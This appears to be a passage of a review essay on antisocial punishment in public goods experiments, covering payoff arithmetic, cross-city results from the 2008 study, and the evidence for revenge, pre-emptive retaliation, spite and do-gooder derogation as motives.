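# Why cooperators get punished: revenge, pre-emptive retaliation, spite and do-gooder derogation

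## The experiments in which cooperators are punished

Antisocial punishment is paying to reduce the earnings of someone who gave at least as much to a common project as the punisher did. Experimental economists came across it while studying why ordinary people spend money to penalise free riders, who give little or nothing to a shared project but still take their share of the proceeds. Punishing free riders can keep cooperation going among strangers, but some of the penalties fall on the people who gave the most. This seems odd, because the punisher loses money to hurt someone whose giving has just made the punisher richer. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in their review *Homo homini lupus?*, trace the earliest record of antisocial punishment to a 1992 experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner. Researchers commonly propose four motives: revenge for earlier punishment, retaliation against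 punishment that the punisher expects, spite, and resentment of people whose good conduct makes others look bad.

### The game

Most of the evidence comes from the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides, at the same moment as the others, how many to keep and how many to give to a project that pays every member of the group equally. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the version that later work usually takes as its reference point. Their groups had four members. Everyone got 20 tokens per round, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever had given it. Writing g for a contribution, player i earned

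20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

The giver therefore loses a net 0.6 tokens for each token given, while the group receives 1.6. The four players earn 20 tokens each if they all keep everything and 32 each if they all give everything.

Suppose three players give 20 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing. The project holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors end up with 24, and the free rider, who also kept the original 20, has 44. If the free rider had also given 20, they would have ended up with 32, so free riding earned them 12 extra tokens.

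In the punishment stage, players see what each of the others gave and can assign between zero and ten points to every other member. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target, a punishment ratio of 1:3. If a contributor assigns one point to the free rider, the contributor drops to 23 tokens and the free rider to 41. Four points from any combination of the other players cancel the 12 tokens gained by free riding. This costs the punishers only four tokens in total, so they can deter free riding cheaply if any of them are willing to pay.

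Nothing in the rules fixes the direction, though. The free rider can spend a token on a contributor, which leaves the free rider with 43 and the contributor with 21. One contributor can do the same to another, which leaves them with 23 and 21. (In both cases the punisher finishes two tokens better off relative to the target, which will matter for spite.)

All players chose their points simultaneously, and nobody learned who had punished them. The groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and then ten rounds with it, as Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) explain in *Culture and cooperation*, a later analysis of the same 280 groups. A player who lost tokens in one round could thus respond in the next, but only by guessing who had punished them. Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, calculated that a punished player who had given less than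 the group average and assumed that the punisher had given more would be right about 90% of the time in the more cooperative cities and 75% of the time in the less cooperative ones.

Standard theory predicts that none of this will happen. A player who cares only about money never punishes in the last round, because punishing costs tokens and there are no later rounds in which to recover them. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat of punishment isn't credible in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first. Without a credible threat, nobody gives anything.

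Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this prediction with 112 students in Zurich and found nearly the reverse. Their game had the same contribution stage, but punishment worked differently. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings, and the cost to the punisher rose more and more steeply with the number of points. In groups that stayed together, average contributions were 17.0 tokens with punishment and 7.5 without. Players mostly punished low contributors, who lost more the further they fell below the average of the others. Players who gave more than the average lost much less, and their losses did not vary systematically with how much more they gave. But they did lose something, and Fehr and Gächter discussed the reasons in a footnote.

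### Which punishments count

Herrmann and colleagues classify punishment by comparing the target's contribution with the punisher's. They call it punishment of free riding if the target gave less, and antisocial punishment if the target gave the same or more. Antisocial punishment therefore includes punishment of equals as well as of high contributors, who gave more than the punisher.

Antisocial punishment includes fines on players who gave the same amount as the punisher, and these fines fit some motives better than others. Someone who gave 20 and fines another player who gave 20 can hardly resent being shown up, because the other player gave no more. A player who wants to out-earn everybody has as much reason to fine an equal as a high contributor. A player seeking revenge may also fine an equal, but would normally suspect those who gave more of having imposed the earlier fine. A large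 total of antisocial punishment that combines fines on equals and on high contributors is therefore weak evidence for resentment of do-gooders in particular.

According to Thöni (2013), in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman had already used the term "perverse punishment" in 2006 for fines on anyone who gave more than the group average. This definition and that of antisocial punishment can classify the same fine differently. Suppose four players contribute 0, 6, 14 and 20, for an average of 10. If the player who gave 0 fines the one who gave 6, the fine is antisocial because the target gave more than the punisher, but it is not perverse because the target gave less than the average. If the player who gave 20 fines the one who gave 14, the fine is perverse but not antisocial. The choice of definition matters little for comparisons between cities.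 Fu and Putterman computed both shares for all 16 cities of the 2008 study and found a rank correlation of 0.93 between them. Average contributions fall as either share rises.

The word "antisocial" also suggests more than its definition contains. Sylwester and colleagues point out that it refers to who is punished, not to the punishment's effect. A player who gave 10 and fines one who gave 12 may be clumsily trying to get that player to give 20.

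### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. They recruited students of similar ages and similar, mostly middle-class backgrounds so that differences in play would reflect the societies rather than the mix of participants.

Punishment of free riders varied only modestly from city to city (p = 0.059). Antisocial punishment varied enormously. Boston had the least, and Muscat the most, with Athens and Riyadh close behind it. At that end of the range, people fined those who had given as much as themselves or more about as harshly as those who had given less. Average contributions, in tokens out of 20, went as follows in nine of the cities, which run here from the least antisocial punishment to the most:

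| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston. Across the 16 cities, these contributions had a rank correlation of −0.90 with antisocial punishment. Without punishment, participants in Muscat contributed slightly more than those in Boston, and those in Melbourne contributed the least, so the differences between these cities appear mainly when people can fine each other. The punishment option raised contributions at least weakly in 11 cities and made no significant difference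 in the other five. The game without punishment always came first, so practice could account for part of any change, but Fehr and Gächter had run both orders in Zurich and found that punishment raised contributions either way.

A correlation across 16 cities cannot show whether antisocial punishment causes low contributions, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Cities that gave little in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been fined, later had more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.78). The experiment in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* set the level of cooperation directly in a two-person game and found that more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the opposite of the pattern across cities.

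Comparisons within cities are better evidence. Herrmann and colleagues compared groups while holding constant the city and the group's first-round contributions. Each additional point of average antisocial punishment was associated with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed per player in the remaining rounds. In Fu and Putterman's estimates for individual players, each token spent on antisocial punishment lowered the target's next contribution by about 0.15 tokens, while each token spent by a punisher who had contributed more than the target raised it by about 0.53. Antisocial punishment seems to discourage contributions directly, but the effect is small and uneven. Sylwester and colleagues report that in 12 of 16 cities it was not associated with lower contributions afterwards.

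Antisocial punishment probably also harms cooperation indirectly. Low contributors who were fined raised their contributions much less in cities with a lot of antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.87). If giving more does not protect people from punishment, a fine for giving little loses most of its effect. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, found the same damage to cooperation in Southern Europe, but only in the standard game. When the smallest contribution in the group determined what everyone received, punishment raised contributions substantially in the same culture.

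Even in Muscat and Riyadh, the 2008 data do not show that players punish cooperators more than free riders. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed those data to measure how the punishment a player receives changes with each extra token the player contributes. A positive value of this measure, the targeting slope, would mean that players single out contributors. The slope was not positive in any of the 16 cities. In general, each extra token contributed brought between 0.05 and 0.10 tokens less punishment, but in Riyadh and Muscat there was no significant relation. People who gave between 1 and 9 tokens were more willing to fine full contributors than people who gave between 10 and 19 were.

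Herrmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in two national measures of the surrounding societies. They assessed norms of civic cooperation with the World Values Survey, in which people rate how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits they have no right to, or dodge fares. They assessed the rule of law with an index of confidence in contracts, police and courts. One idea behind these tests is that people shun private revenge where they trust courts and police. Antisocial punishment was harsher where either measure was low, even with the other held constant (p < 0.05 for both). Punishment of free riders was harsher where civic norms were strong, but it was not significantly related to the rule of law.

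These links deserve some caution because the statistics treat each group of four as an independent observation, although the two measures vary only by country. There are only 15 countries, nearly all with a single sample of students, and countries such as Denmark and Oman differ in many other ways. Antisocial punishment also correlated strongly with a standard measure of how collectivist a society is, and with so few countries it is hard to tell which of these characteristics accounts for the punishment.

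### Where the list of motives comes from

The footnote in Fehr and Gächter draws on a questionnaire participants filled in after the experiment. It gives five possible reasons why someone who gave more than average might still get fined.

Two of these explanations involve no hostility to cooperators. The first is that players make mistakes, and since the game allows fines but no rewards, every mistake is recorded as a fine. The second is that a player who gave 20 may regard a contribution of 15 as too low even when it is above the average.

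The other three explanations are still considered today. Some players want to earn more than the others and will pay to reduce the others' earnings. Some free riders punish cooperators because they expect cooperators to punish them. Fehr and Gächter called this "spiteful revenge", but pre-emptive retaliation is a better name, since there is nothing yet to avenge. In "blind revenge", a player who lost tokens in the last round assumes that cooperators were responsible and punishes cooperators in this one. The revenge is blind because the software shuffled the order of the contributions on the screen, so players could not follow one another from round to round and might well punish the wrong person.

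Herrmann and colleagues added to the list of explanations eight years later. They thought revenge was the likely explanation in most cities. They added a taste for dominance and a competitive personality to the wish for higher relative earnings, and noted that people with these traits might fine equals as well. They also included do-gooder derogation, a term they took from the psychologist Benoît Monin, in which low contributors may punish high contributors for showing them up. They mentioned suspicion of people who seem too generous, a wish to punish anyone who departs from what the group does, and hostility to outsiders. Thöni later proposed inequality aversion, the dislike of unequal earnings.

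Spite in the strict sense means accepting a loss to make someone else worse off, with no provocation and no later gain. Wanting to be ahead of others is one form of spite, and the one the experiments can most easily measure.

### Why one fine fits every motive

In the earlier example, three players gave 20 tokens each and one gave nothing. In round six, the free rider spends two tokens to take six from one of the contributors. The free rider may have lost nine tokens in round five and blame the contributors, or may expect to lose nine more shortly. The free rider may also want to extend a lead of 20 tokens, or dislike how giving nothing looks next to three contributions of 20. The data record only contributions and fines, which would be the same under any of these motives.

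A larger sample of the same kind does not help much, because in a fixed group the circumstances that could prompt each motive occur together. A player who gives nothing round after round is fined repeatedly, and so has past punishment to avenge and good reason to expect more. The same player usually starts the punishment stage with the highest earnings, and also looks worst compared with the rest of the group. Finding that low contributors do most of the antisocial punishment would therefore not be evidence for one motive over the others.

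Because punishment is anonymous, players who want revenge have to guess from contributions who fined them. Revenge against one unknown punisher therefore looks like hostility to high contributors in general. If players knew who had fined them, they would target that person, and a cooperator who had never punished anyone would be safe from revenge.

Thöni, who co-wrote the 2008 study, wrote in 2013 that its design could not separate the motives and that no experiment had yet explored them systematically. The data do contain one usable clue, the amount of punishment each player had received in the previous round.

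## Revenge for punishment already received

Revenge is a response to earlier harm, so the fines a player receives in one round should be linked to the fines that player imposes in the next. Herrmann and colleagues found this link, but it is less clear that revenge caused it, because their players never learned who had fined them and fines tend to cluster in certain groups for other reasons.

### Guessing who imposed the fine

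Suppose a player gave nothing in round five, while the other three gave 18, 18 and 4, and exactly one of those three fined the player. The player expects a high contributor to fine a free rider with probability 0.6 and a low contributor to do so with probability 0.1.

The probability that the first high contributor imposed a fine and the other two players did not is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.216. The probability is the same for the second high contributor. For the low contributor it is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016. Dividing each number by their total, 0.448, gives about a 48% chance for each high contributor that they imposed the fine, and about 4% for the low contributor.

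If the reshuffled contributions in round six are 19, 17 and 5, the player can reasonably guess that the two suspects gave 19 and 17. Fining both will almost certainly punish the culprit, but also someone innocent. Fining only one misses the culprit slightly more than half the time. So a player who reasons well and only wants revenge will still regularly fine cooperators who have done nothing to them.

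Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, point out that players in a fixed group can also retaliate by contributing less. This is cheaper than fining someone. With the payoffs of the 2008 study, a player who withholds ten tokens gains six and costs each of the others four. But players who already contribute nothing cannot retaliate this way, which may be one reason why free riders who want revenge resort to fines.

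The guess becomes less reliable as the assumed gap between high and low contributors shrinks. If their probabilities of punishing were 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.6 and 0.1, the chances would be 39%, 39% and 23%, and if they were equal, the player would have no reason to suspect cooperators. Andrews found that in many of the 16 cities high contributors were no more likely to punish than low contributors were. I think this is mostly not a problem for the revenge explanation, although it looks like a serious one.

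To guess who fined them, free riders only need to know who tends to fine free riders, and Andrews found that full contributors did this more often than people who gave nothing. Fu and Putterman's estimates also suggest that such a guess is usually right, though it is least reliable in the cities with the most antisocial punishment.

Even players who correctly guess who fined them may not take revenge. Sylwester and colleagues note that a player who suspects a cooperator may conclude that the fine was deserved.

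### The 2008 test

Herrmann and colleagues estimated how a player's antisocial punishment in one round varied with the punishment that player had received in the previous round, holding constant what the punisher and the target had contributed. In the pooled data from 16 cities, players who had been punished more heavily imposed more antisocial punishment, and the effect was highly significant. When each city was analyzed separately, the effect was significant at the 1% level in seven, weakly significant in two, positive but insignificant in six, and negative but insignificant in one.

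Chance alone is a poor explanation for this. If there were no link in any city, and positive and negative estimates were equally likely, at least 15 of the 16 estimates would be positive only about once in 3,900 tries.

But the evidence for this effect is weaker in the cities where cooperators were punished most. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) finds that, among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, only Samara and Seoul had estimates that reached even the 5% significance level. The estimates for Muscat, Athens, Riyadh, Minsk, Istanbul and Dnipropetrovsk did not. The other five clearly significant results came from Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen, where people contributed a lot and rarely fined cooperators.

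Revenge may still have occurred in Muscat or Athens. The cities averaged fewer than 20 groups each, so an effect of a reasonable size could easily miss statistical significance. Where many players receive fines in most rounds, there is also less contrast between players with something to avenge and those without. Still, the evidence for revenge is weakest in the cities where antisocial punishment most needs explaining.

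### How the link can arise without revenge

Suppose half of all groups are quarrelsome and half are quiet. In a quarrelsome group, each player has a 50% chance of being fined each round and a 50% chance of fining a cooperator. In a quiet group, both chances are 10%. Nobody reacts to anything, so one round doesn't affect the next.

Five out of six players who were fined in the last round belong to quarrelsome groups, because most fines occur there. As a result, 43% of the players who were fined then fine a cooperator, compared with 24% of those who were not. A researcher who pooled the two kinds of group would find a strong link between punishment received and punishment dealt, even though nobody in this example is taking revenge.

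The same arithmetic applies to differences between people. Someone who habitually annoys others and fines cooperators will do both in most rounds. In *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) reanalysed Fehr and Gächter's data along with data from their own experiments. They concluded that most participant pools contain a few people aggressive enough to change the outcome for their whole group. A few such people could create differences between individuals and between groups.

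Controlling for contributions removes some of this problem, because low contributors receive more fines. It doesn't account for differences in temper between players who contribute the same amount, or for differences in quarrelling between groups with the same contributions.

Such differences seem to matter. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* sorts the participants of the 2008 study by whom they punished. In Boston, 10% fined both people who contributed more than they did and people who contributed less, compared with 55% in Athens. The paper also reports that 47% of players in Zurich punished nobody after a fine, compared with 73% otherwise. Punishing only high contributors was 14 percentage points more common after a fine, and punishing only low contributors was 10 points more common. Revenge on suspected cooperators would explain the first increase but not the second. Both increases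 would be expected if some people and groups punish more than others.

A better test would check whether the same person, in the same group, punishes cooperators more after being punished than after a round in which they weren't. Herrmann and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can rerun the analysis with controls for lasting differences between people and groups. The same objection applies to the retaliation correlation, including when researchers calculate it for language models.

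Even a clear result from that test would leave one ambiguity, because a player who has just been fined has reason both to be angry and to expect another fine. Experimenters could help separate the two by having the computer impose some fines at random and telling players that it had done so. Such a fine costs the player the same amount, but the player has nobody to blame for it and learns little from it about what the others will do next.

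### Changing the groups

Another approach is to remove the opportunity for revenge. The Haifa experiment in *Punishment Strategies across Societies* used the same payoffs and the same 1:3 punishment ratio as the 2008 study, with 192 students. Some stayed in the same group of four for six rounds with punishment. The others changed groups every round and never met anyone twice, so they could not take revenge on the person who had fined them. If revenge causes most antisocial punishment, antisocial punishment should be much less common when groups change.

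Players spent about the same amount on fining cooperators in both versions, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). The punishment a player had received in the previous round also did not predict how much that player punished cooperators in either version.

The comparison between versions is fairly weak evidence. Everyone in a session with changing groups affects everyone else, so that version provided only five independent observations, compared with 18 for the fixed groups, and a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. People may also take out their anger on strangers who resemble the person they blame. But this should have produced a link with the previous round's fines, so the absence of that link is stronger evidence against revenge than the similar totals are.

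The paper's other argument against revenge is less convincing. Just 3% of the Haifa participants in fixed groups and 5% in changing groups fined only cooperators, and most of those who fined cooperators also fined free riders. But someone who fined a free rider in round two and then fined a cooperator in round five out of revenge would also have fined both.

### When players know who fined them

Researchers don't have to infer revenge from a correlation between rounds if players can see who fined them and respond at once. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) added a stage to the usual game. In this stage, players learned how many points each of the others had assigned to them, and could then pay to reduce the earnings of only those who had assigned them points.

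Players retaliated against 25% of fines in groups that changed every round and 30% in fixed groups. Retaliation could deter further fines, but deterrence has much less value when groups change and nobody can recognise anyone from an earlier round. Players still retaliated almost as often in these groups, which suggests that many of them wanted to return the harm for its own sake.

Punished players retaliated more harshly in fixed groups, where 41% of the responses exceeded the original fine, compared with 13% in changing groups. Each figure is based on only about 30 responses. The later paper *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) attributes the responses partly to strategy and partly to a desire to reciprocate.

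This design is a limited test of motive because players could punish only those who had fined them. A spiteful player who would gladly have punished anyone would also have looked vengeful.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues removed that restriction. They had 120 students in Rennes play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, and in most versions of the game a second punishment stage followed the first. The versions differed in what players learned in between:

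- In "Revenge Only", players learned who had fined them and by how much, but nothing about fines on others.
- In "Full Information", they saw every fine.
- In "No Revenge", they saw the fines on others but not who had fined them.

Players could then fine anyone. In all three versions, they assigned more points to people who had assigned more points to them, after allowing for what those people had contributed. The estimated response was strongest in Revenge Only, at 1.15, compared with 0.52 in Full Information. These coefficients come from a statistical model that allows for the many cases in which players assigned no points, so they don't translate directly into points assigned per point received. In Revenge Only the response was just as strong in the first round, when players had no earlier round to hold a grudge from, so feuds that build up over time can't be the whole explanation.

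The coefficient of 0.66 for No Revenge is odd because players did not know who had fined them. Denant-Boemont and colleagues suggest "blind vengeance", in which players saw who was fining others heavily and assumed that the same people had fined them. But in the same analysis, people who fined others more than average received fewer points in return, other things being equal, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

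Players may have guessed well in some other way. Part of the coefficient may also have nothing to do with revenge, because the analysis does not separately control for the contribution of the player who strikes back. Free riders who receive many fines and also impose many would therefore raise it. If so, the Full Information result, which is no larger, is weaker evidence of revenge than it appears. The Revenge Only result is stronger evidence, although that analysis used fewer controls.

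Cinyabuguma and colleagues tested whether people would punish punishers without knowing which individuals those punishers had fined. According to Denant-Boemont and colleagues, players learned only how much of each person's earlier punishment had gone to high, average and low contributors. Those who had fined high contributors were punished most, but those who had fined low contributors were also punished more than those who had not. *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2006) found that this second stage of punishment reduced the punishment of high contributors but created a new kind of misdirected punishment. In their earlier paper, Cinyabuguma and colleagues interpreted this as retaliation moving from one level of the game to the next. That is plausible, since free riders had reason to resent anyone known for fining free riders, but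 the design kept them from knowing whether that person had ever fined them.

### Anger in people who behaved badly

Hopfensitz and Reuben (2009), in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, used a simpler game with two players to examine whether free riders would want revenge for a fine they had earned. The first player could send 50 points, which the experimenters multiplied by six, and the second player then returned 150, 50 or nothing. The first player could then pay one point to remove four from the second player. A second player who lost points could strike back at the same price, and the exchange continued until one of them stopped or ran out of points.

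About two thirds of the second players who returned less than 150 received a fine, and 40% of those who could strike back did so. The pairs never met again, so there was little to gain from a reputation for toughness. Participants also rated their emotions before making their decisions. People who had behaved unkindly still reported anger when the other player fined them, and those who were angrier were more likely to retaliate. Guilt reduced retaliation.

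These are self-reports, and the experiment did not manipulate anger, so they cannot establish that anger caused the retaliation. They do fit more recent evidence. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had teams of three discuss each decision and then coded the conversations. They found that counter-punishment came mainly from an emotional reaction to the fine.

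All of these games make revenge easier than the 2008 experiment did, because players either know who punished them or can retaliate immediately. The games show that a substantial minority of people will pay to retaliate, but they are much weaker evidence of how often people will wait until the next round and pay to punish someone they only suspect.

### Revenge or a dislike of inequality

A fine makes its target poorer, so a player who strikes back might be trying to restore equality instead of taking revenge. The two motives would sometimes lead the player to punish different people.

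Suppose again that three players give 20 tokens each and a fourth gives nothing, so that the contributors have 24 tokens and the free rider has 44. One contributor spends eight tokens on fining the free rider. The free rider drops to 20, the punisher drops to 16, and the other two contributors stay at 24. A free rider who dislikes being behind should now punish one of the two contributors who did not fine anyone, since only they have more tokens, whereas one who wants revenge should punish the punisher, who already has the fewest tokens in the group.

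Players in the Full Information game had this kind of choice, and they tended to punish the people who had fined them, even though those people had paid to do so. This supports revenge as an explanation, subject to the doubts about that estimate.

Hopfensitz and Reuben's game allows a similar check. A second player who returns nothing has 400 points and the first player has 100. Each point the first player spends on punishment takes four from the second, so the second player has four times as much as the first until both reach zero. A second player who retaliates therefore cannot be trying to catch up, but could still be trying to get further ahead, because retaliation was cheap.

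In a 2010 experiment by Houser and Xiao, described by Sylwester and colleagues, one person divided a sum of money, and the recipient could then pay a flat $1 to deduct any amount from that person's share. Someone who cared only about equality would deduct just enough to make the two shares equal, but two thirds of the punishers deducted more. This counts against equality as the main motive, though people who wanted status or higher relative earnings would also deduct more. The recipients were also responding to a stingy offer, whereas a free rider who fines a cooperator is responding to a fine or to nothing.

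### Fines that come first

Revenge cannot explain why some people punish cooperators before being punished themselves. Sylwester and colleagues report that participants in Russia did this in one-shot games, more than participants in Switzerland did. People who fine a cooperator in the first round of a longer game also have nothing to avenge, but they may already expect that cooperator to fine them.

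## Retaliating before being punished

*Reciprocity, culture and human cooperation* (Gächter and Herrmann, 2009) found that the amount of antisocial punishment in one-shot public goods games differed greatly between four cities in Russia and Switzerland. Pre-emptive retaliation could explain some of this punishment, if low contributors expect high contributors to fine them and so fine the high contributors at the same time.

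### Who fines cooperators in a one-shot game

If people punish cooperators because they fear being fined themselves, free riders should do it more than others, since they have the most reason to expect a fine. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, collected data that can test this. Each participant first filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three players. Those who gave more when others gave more were classed as conditional cooperators, and those who always gave nothing were classed as free riders. Participants then played a separate one-shot game, in most cases with fines.

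Antisocial punishment was rare. In the first study, where each token spent on a fine removed two, 5% of conditional cooperators and none of the free riders engaged in it. In the second study, 9% of conditional cooperators and 10% of free riders did. The widest gap in the expected direction appeared at a punishment ratio of 1:3, where 19% of free riders and 10% of conditional cooperators punished antisocially. With 94 people in that comparison, the difference was not significant (p = 0.21), though a real difference of that size could easily exist.

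Free riders who expected fines could more simply respond by contributing. In the first study, Weber and colleagues found that 81% of free riders gave exactly what their tables implied when nobody could impose fines, but only 59% did so when fines were possible (p = 0.099). These cautious contributions also weaken the comparison between the two types, because a free rider who gives ten tokens has less to fear than one who gives nothing.

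Participants also rated how angry they were at each group member. In the first study's game with fines, free riders were angrier than conditional cooperators at people who gave more than they did, and Weber and colleagues suggest that the free riders may have been anticipating punishment. The evidence for this is thin. Conditional cooperators became less angry the more generous the other person was, while free riders' anger stayed about level, so free riders did not get angrier at more generous people. The estimated gap was at least as large, though less precise, in the game without fines, where there was no punishment to anticipate. In the second study the gap was close to zero.

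### What a player could gain by hitting first

Suppose again that a free rider has 44 tokens and the three contributors in the group have 24 each. The free rider expects the contributors to assign four points between them, which would take away 12 tokens, and spends two tokens to take six from one of them. Everyone assigns points at the same time, so this doesn't prevent the contributors' punishment. The free rider finishes with 30 tokens, instead of the 32 left without retaliating.

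The phrase "pre-emptive retaliation" covers at least three reasons for doing this, and they need different conditions to make sense.

One possible motive is disarmament, where the free rider fines the contributor so that the contributor can't fine them. This is what pre-emption means in war, but it is impossible in the standard game because a fine can't stop another fine in the same round. For disarmament to work, one player would have to move first, and the punishment would have to remove the target's means of responding, either directly or by taking the money that pays for fines.

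Even then, disarming the contributors could be expensive. If players had to pay for fines out of what they had left, the free rider would need eight points to strip one contributor of 24 tokens, and 24 points to do the same to all three. That would leave the free rider with 20 tokens. Waiting would be worse only if the contributors were going to assign the free rider more than eight points in total. People have a much stronger reason to strike first in a game where one cheap fine removes the other side's ability to respond.

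Another reason is deterrence. The free rider accepts a loss now to make contributors slower to impose fines later. Deterrence requires later rounds with the same people, so it cannot explain fines in one-shot games or in the last round of a repeated game, unless people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where they usually meet again.

Deterrence also works badly when fines are anonymous and come first. A threat can change contributors' behaviour when they can avoid the penalty by not fining anyone, but a contributor who loses six tokens before fining anyone has learned only that contributors lose tokens. That might discourage contributing, which free riders depend on. A fine that follows the contributor's own fine is easier to recognise as a response to it, but hard to tell apart from revenge. The Haifa result counts against deterrence as well as revenge, since players in changing groups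 had little to gain from deterring anyone and still fined cooperators about as heavily.

The remaining motive is anger at the prospect of being fined. The free rider expects the contributors to fine them and wants the contributors to lose something as well. This is the only one of the three motives that makes sense in a one-shot game with simultaneous fines, because it doesn't depend on later rounds or on preventing the expected fine. It is revenge for something that has not happened yet. Unlike spite, it depends on expecting a fine. A free rider who learned that nobody could fine them would lose this reason for fining cooperators, while a spiteful one would still fine them.

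### Cheung's experiment

In an ordinary public goods game, researchers see only how someone responds to the contributions the other players happened to make. If a free rider is grouped with other free riders, for example, researchers can't see how they would have treated a cooperator. Cheung (2011), in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, avoided this problem by asking people to decide in advance how they would punish in every possible situation. The computer then carried out the decision that matched what the others had actually given, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

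The usual game has too many combinations of contributions for players to state a punishment for each one. Three other players who can each give 0 to 20 tokens produce 9,261 combinations, so a player would have to state 27,783 separate punishments. Cheung instead used groups of three, gave each person six points, and allowed contributions of only 0, 2, 4 or 6. Each point contributed to the project paid half a point to every member. The other two members' contributions could combine in ten ways, so each person made twenty punishment decisions. Players could assign up to three punishment points to each of the others, at a ratio of 1:3.

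The participants were 123 students at an Australian university, none of whom had taken part in an experiment before. They played the game once and received no feedback until the end. After making their decisions, they estimated the total number of punishment points the other two players would assign to them, and earned slightly more if the estimate was accurate.

Half the participants punished in at least one case, and 34 of the 123 (28%) punished antisocially at least once. That share is much higher than in Weber and colleagues' studies, but each person in Cheung's experiment had twenty opportunities to do it.

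Among the 40 people who gave nothing, ten punished. Those ten expected to receive 2.9 punishment points on average, while the other 30 expected 1.0 (p = 0.002). Someone who gave nothing had between 6 and 12 points before punishment, and 2.9 punishment points would take away 8.7 of them.

The same pattern appears at other levels of contribution. The table gives the average number of punishment points people expected, with the number of people in brackets.

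| Own contribution | Never punished | Punished only lower contributors | Sometimes punished equal or higher contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (30) | not possible | 2.90 (10) |
| 2 | 0.92 (12) | 1.00 (4) | 2.42 (12) |
| 4 | 1.33 (12) | 0.82 (11) | 2.00 (8) |
| 6 | 0.50 (8) | 0.67 (12) | 3.50 (4) |

Cheung interpreted this as pre-emptive retaliation. He argued against do-gooder derogation because players who contributed nothing punished generous players slightly less, by an estimated 0.03 punishment points for each extra point the target had given. If free riders resented people for making them look bad, they should have punished a player who gave 6 more heavily than one who gave 2. Cheung also allowed that the punishers might simply have been spiteful and enjoyed being ahead.

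There are other reasons to be cautious about the interpretation. Cheung asked about expected punishment after people had chosen their own punishments, so the expectation may not have come first. People often assume that others are like themselves, and someone who has just decided to fine cooperators may for that reason expect others to hand out fines freely. The bottom row of the table fits this suspicion. Full contributors had the least reason to expect punishment, yet the four of them who punished other full contributors expected more than any other group. (Four people is very few, of course.)

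This objection fails if it means that punishers in general assume everyone else punishes, because people who punished only lower contributors would then also have expected a lot of punishment. They expected 0.78 points on average, slightly less than the 0.98 expected by people who never punished. The objection could still hold in a narrower form, that people who punish indiscriminately expect others to do the same. That is plausible, and Cheung's data can't rule it out.

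Whom the zero contributors punished is a bigger problem for the idea of a calculated pre-emptive strike, and it also counts against do-gooder derogation. People who gave 6 punished low contributors much more than people who gave nothing did, so a zero contributor who wanted to hit their likely punisher first should have targeted high contributors. But Cheung's estimates suggest that zero contributors punished a target less when the target gave more, and punished the same target more when the third player gave more. On these estimates, a zero contributor facing one person who gave nothing and one who gave 6 would have punished the fellow free rider more heavily.

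This leaves a less focused hostility, in which people who expect the group to punish them punish anyone in it. The ten punishers may have expected fines from other free riders, but Cheung asked only how much they expected to be fined in total, not by whom. The method may also have weakened any effect of anger, since people were planning for ten hypothetical cases rather than reacting to something that had just happened.

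To find out whether the expectation causes the attack, an experimenter has to change what people expect. Researchers studying first strikes have done this by removing the other side's ability to attack.

### Games in which striking first protects

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem behind pre-emptive retaliation with an example that Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) retell in *Arms Races and Conflict*. A homeowner surprises a burglar, and both have guns. Even if neither wants the other dead, the homeowner may shoot because the burglar might shoot first, and the burglar might shoot first because the homeowner has this reason to shoot. Each round of this reasoning makes shooting seem more sensible to both.

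Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, studied this problem with a game. Two strangers each start with 1,500 yen and have 60 seconds in which either can press a button. If neither presses it, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other person loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. Half the players pressed the button. When only one of the two could press it, 1 person out of 26 did.

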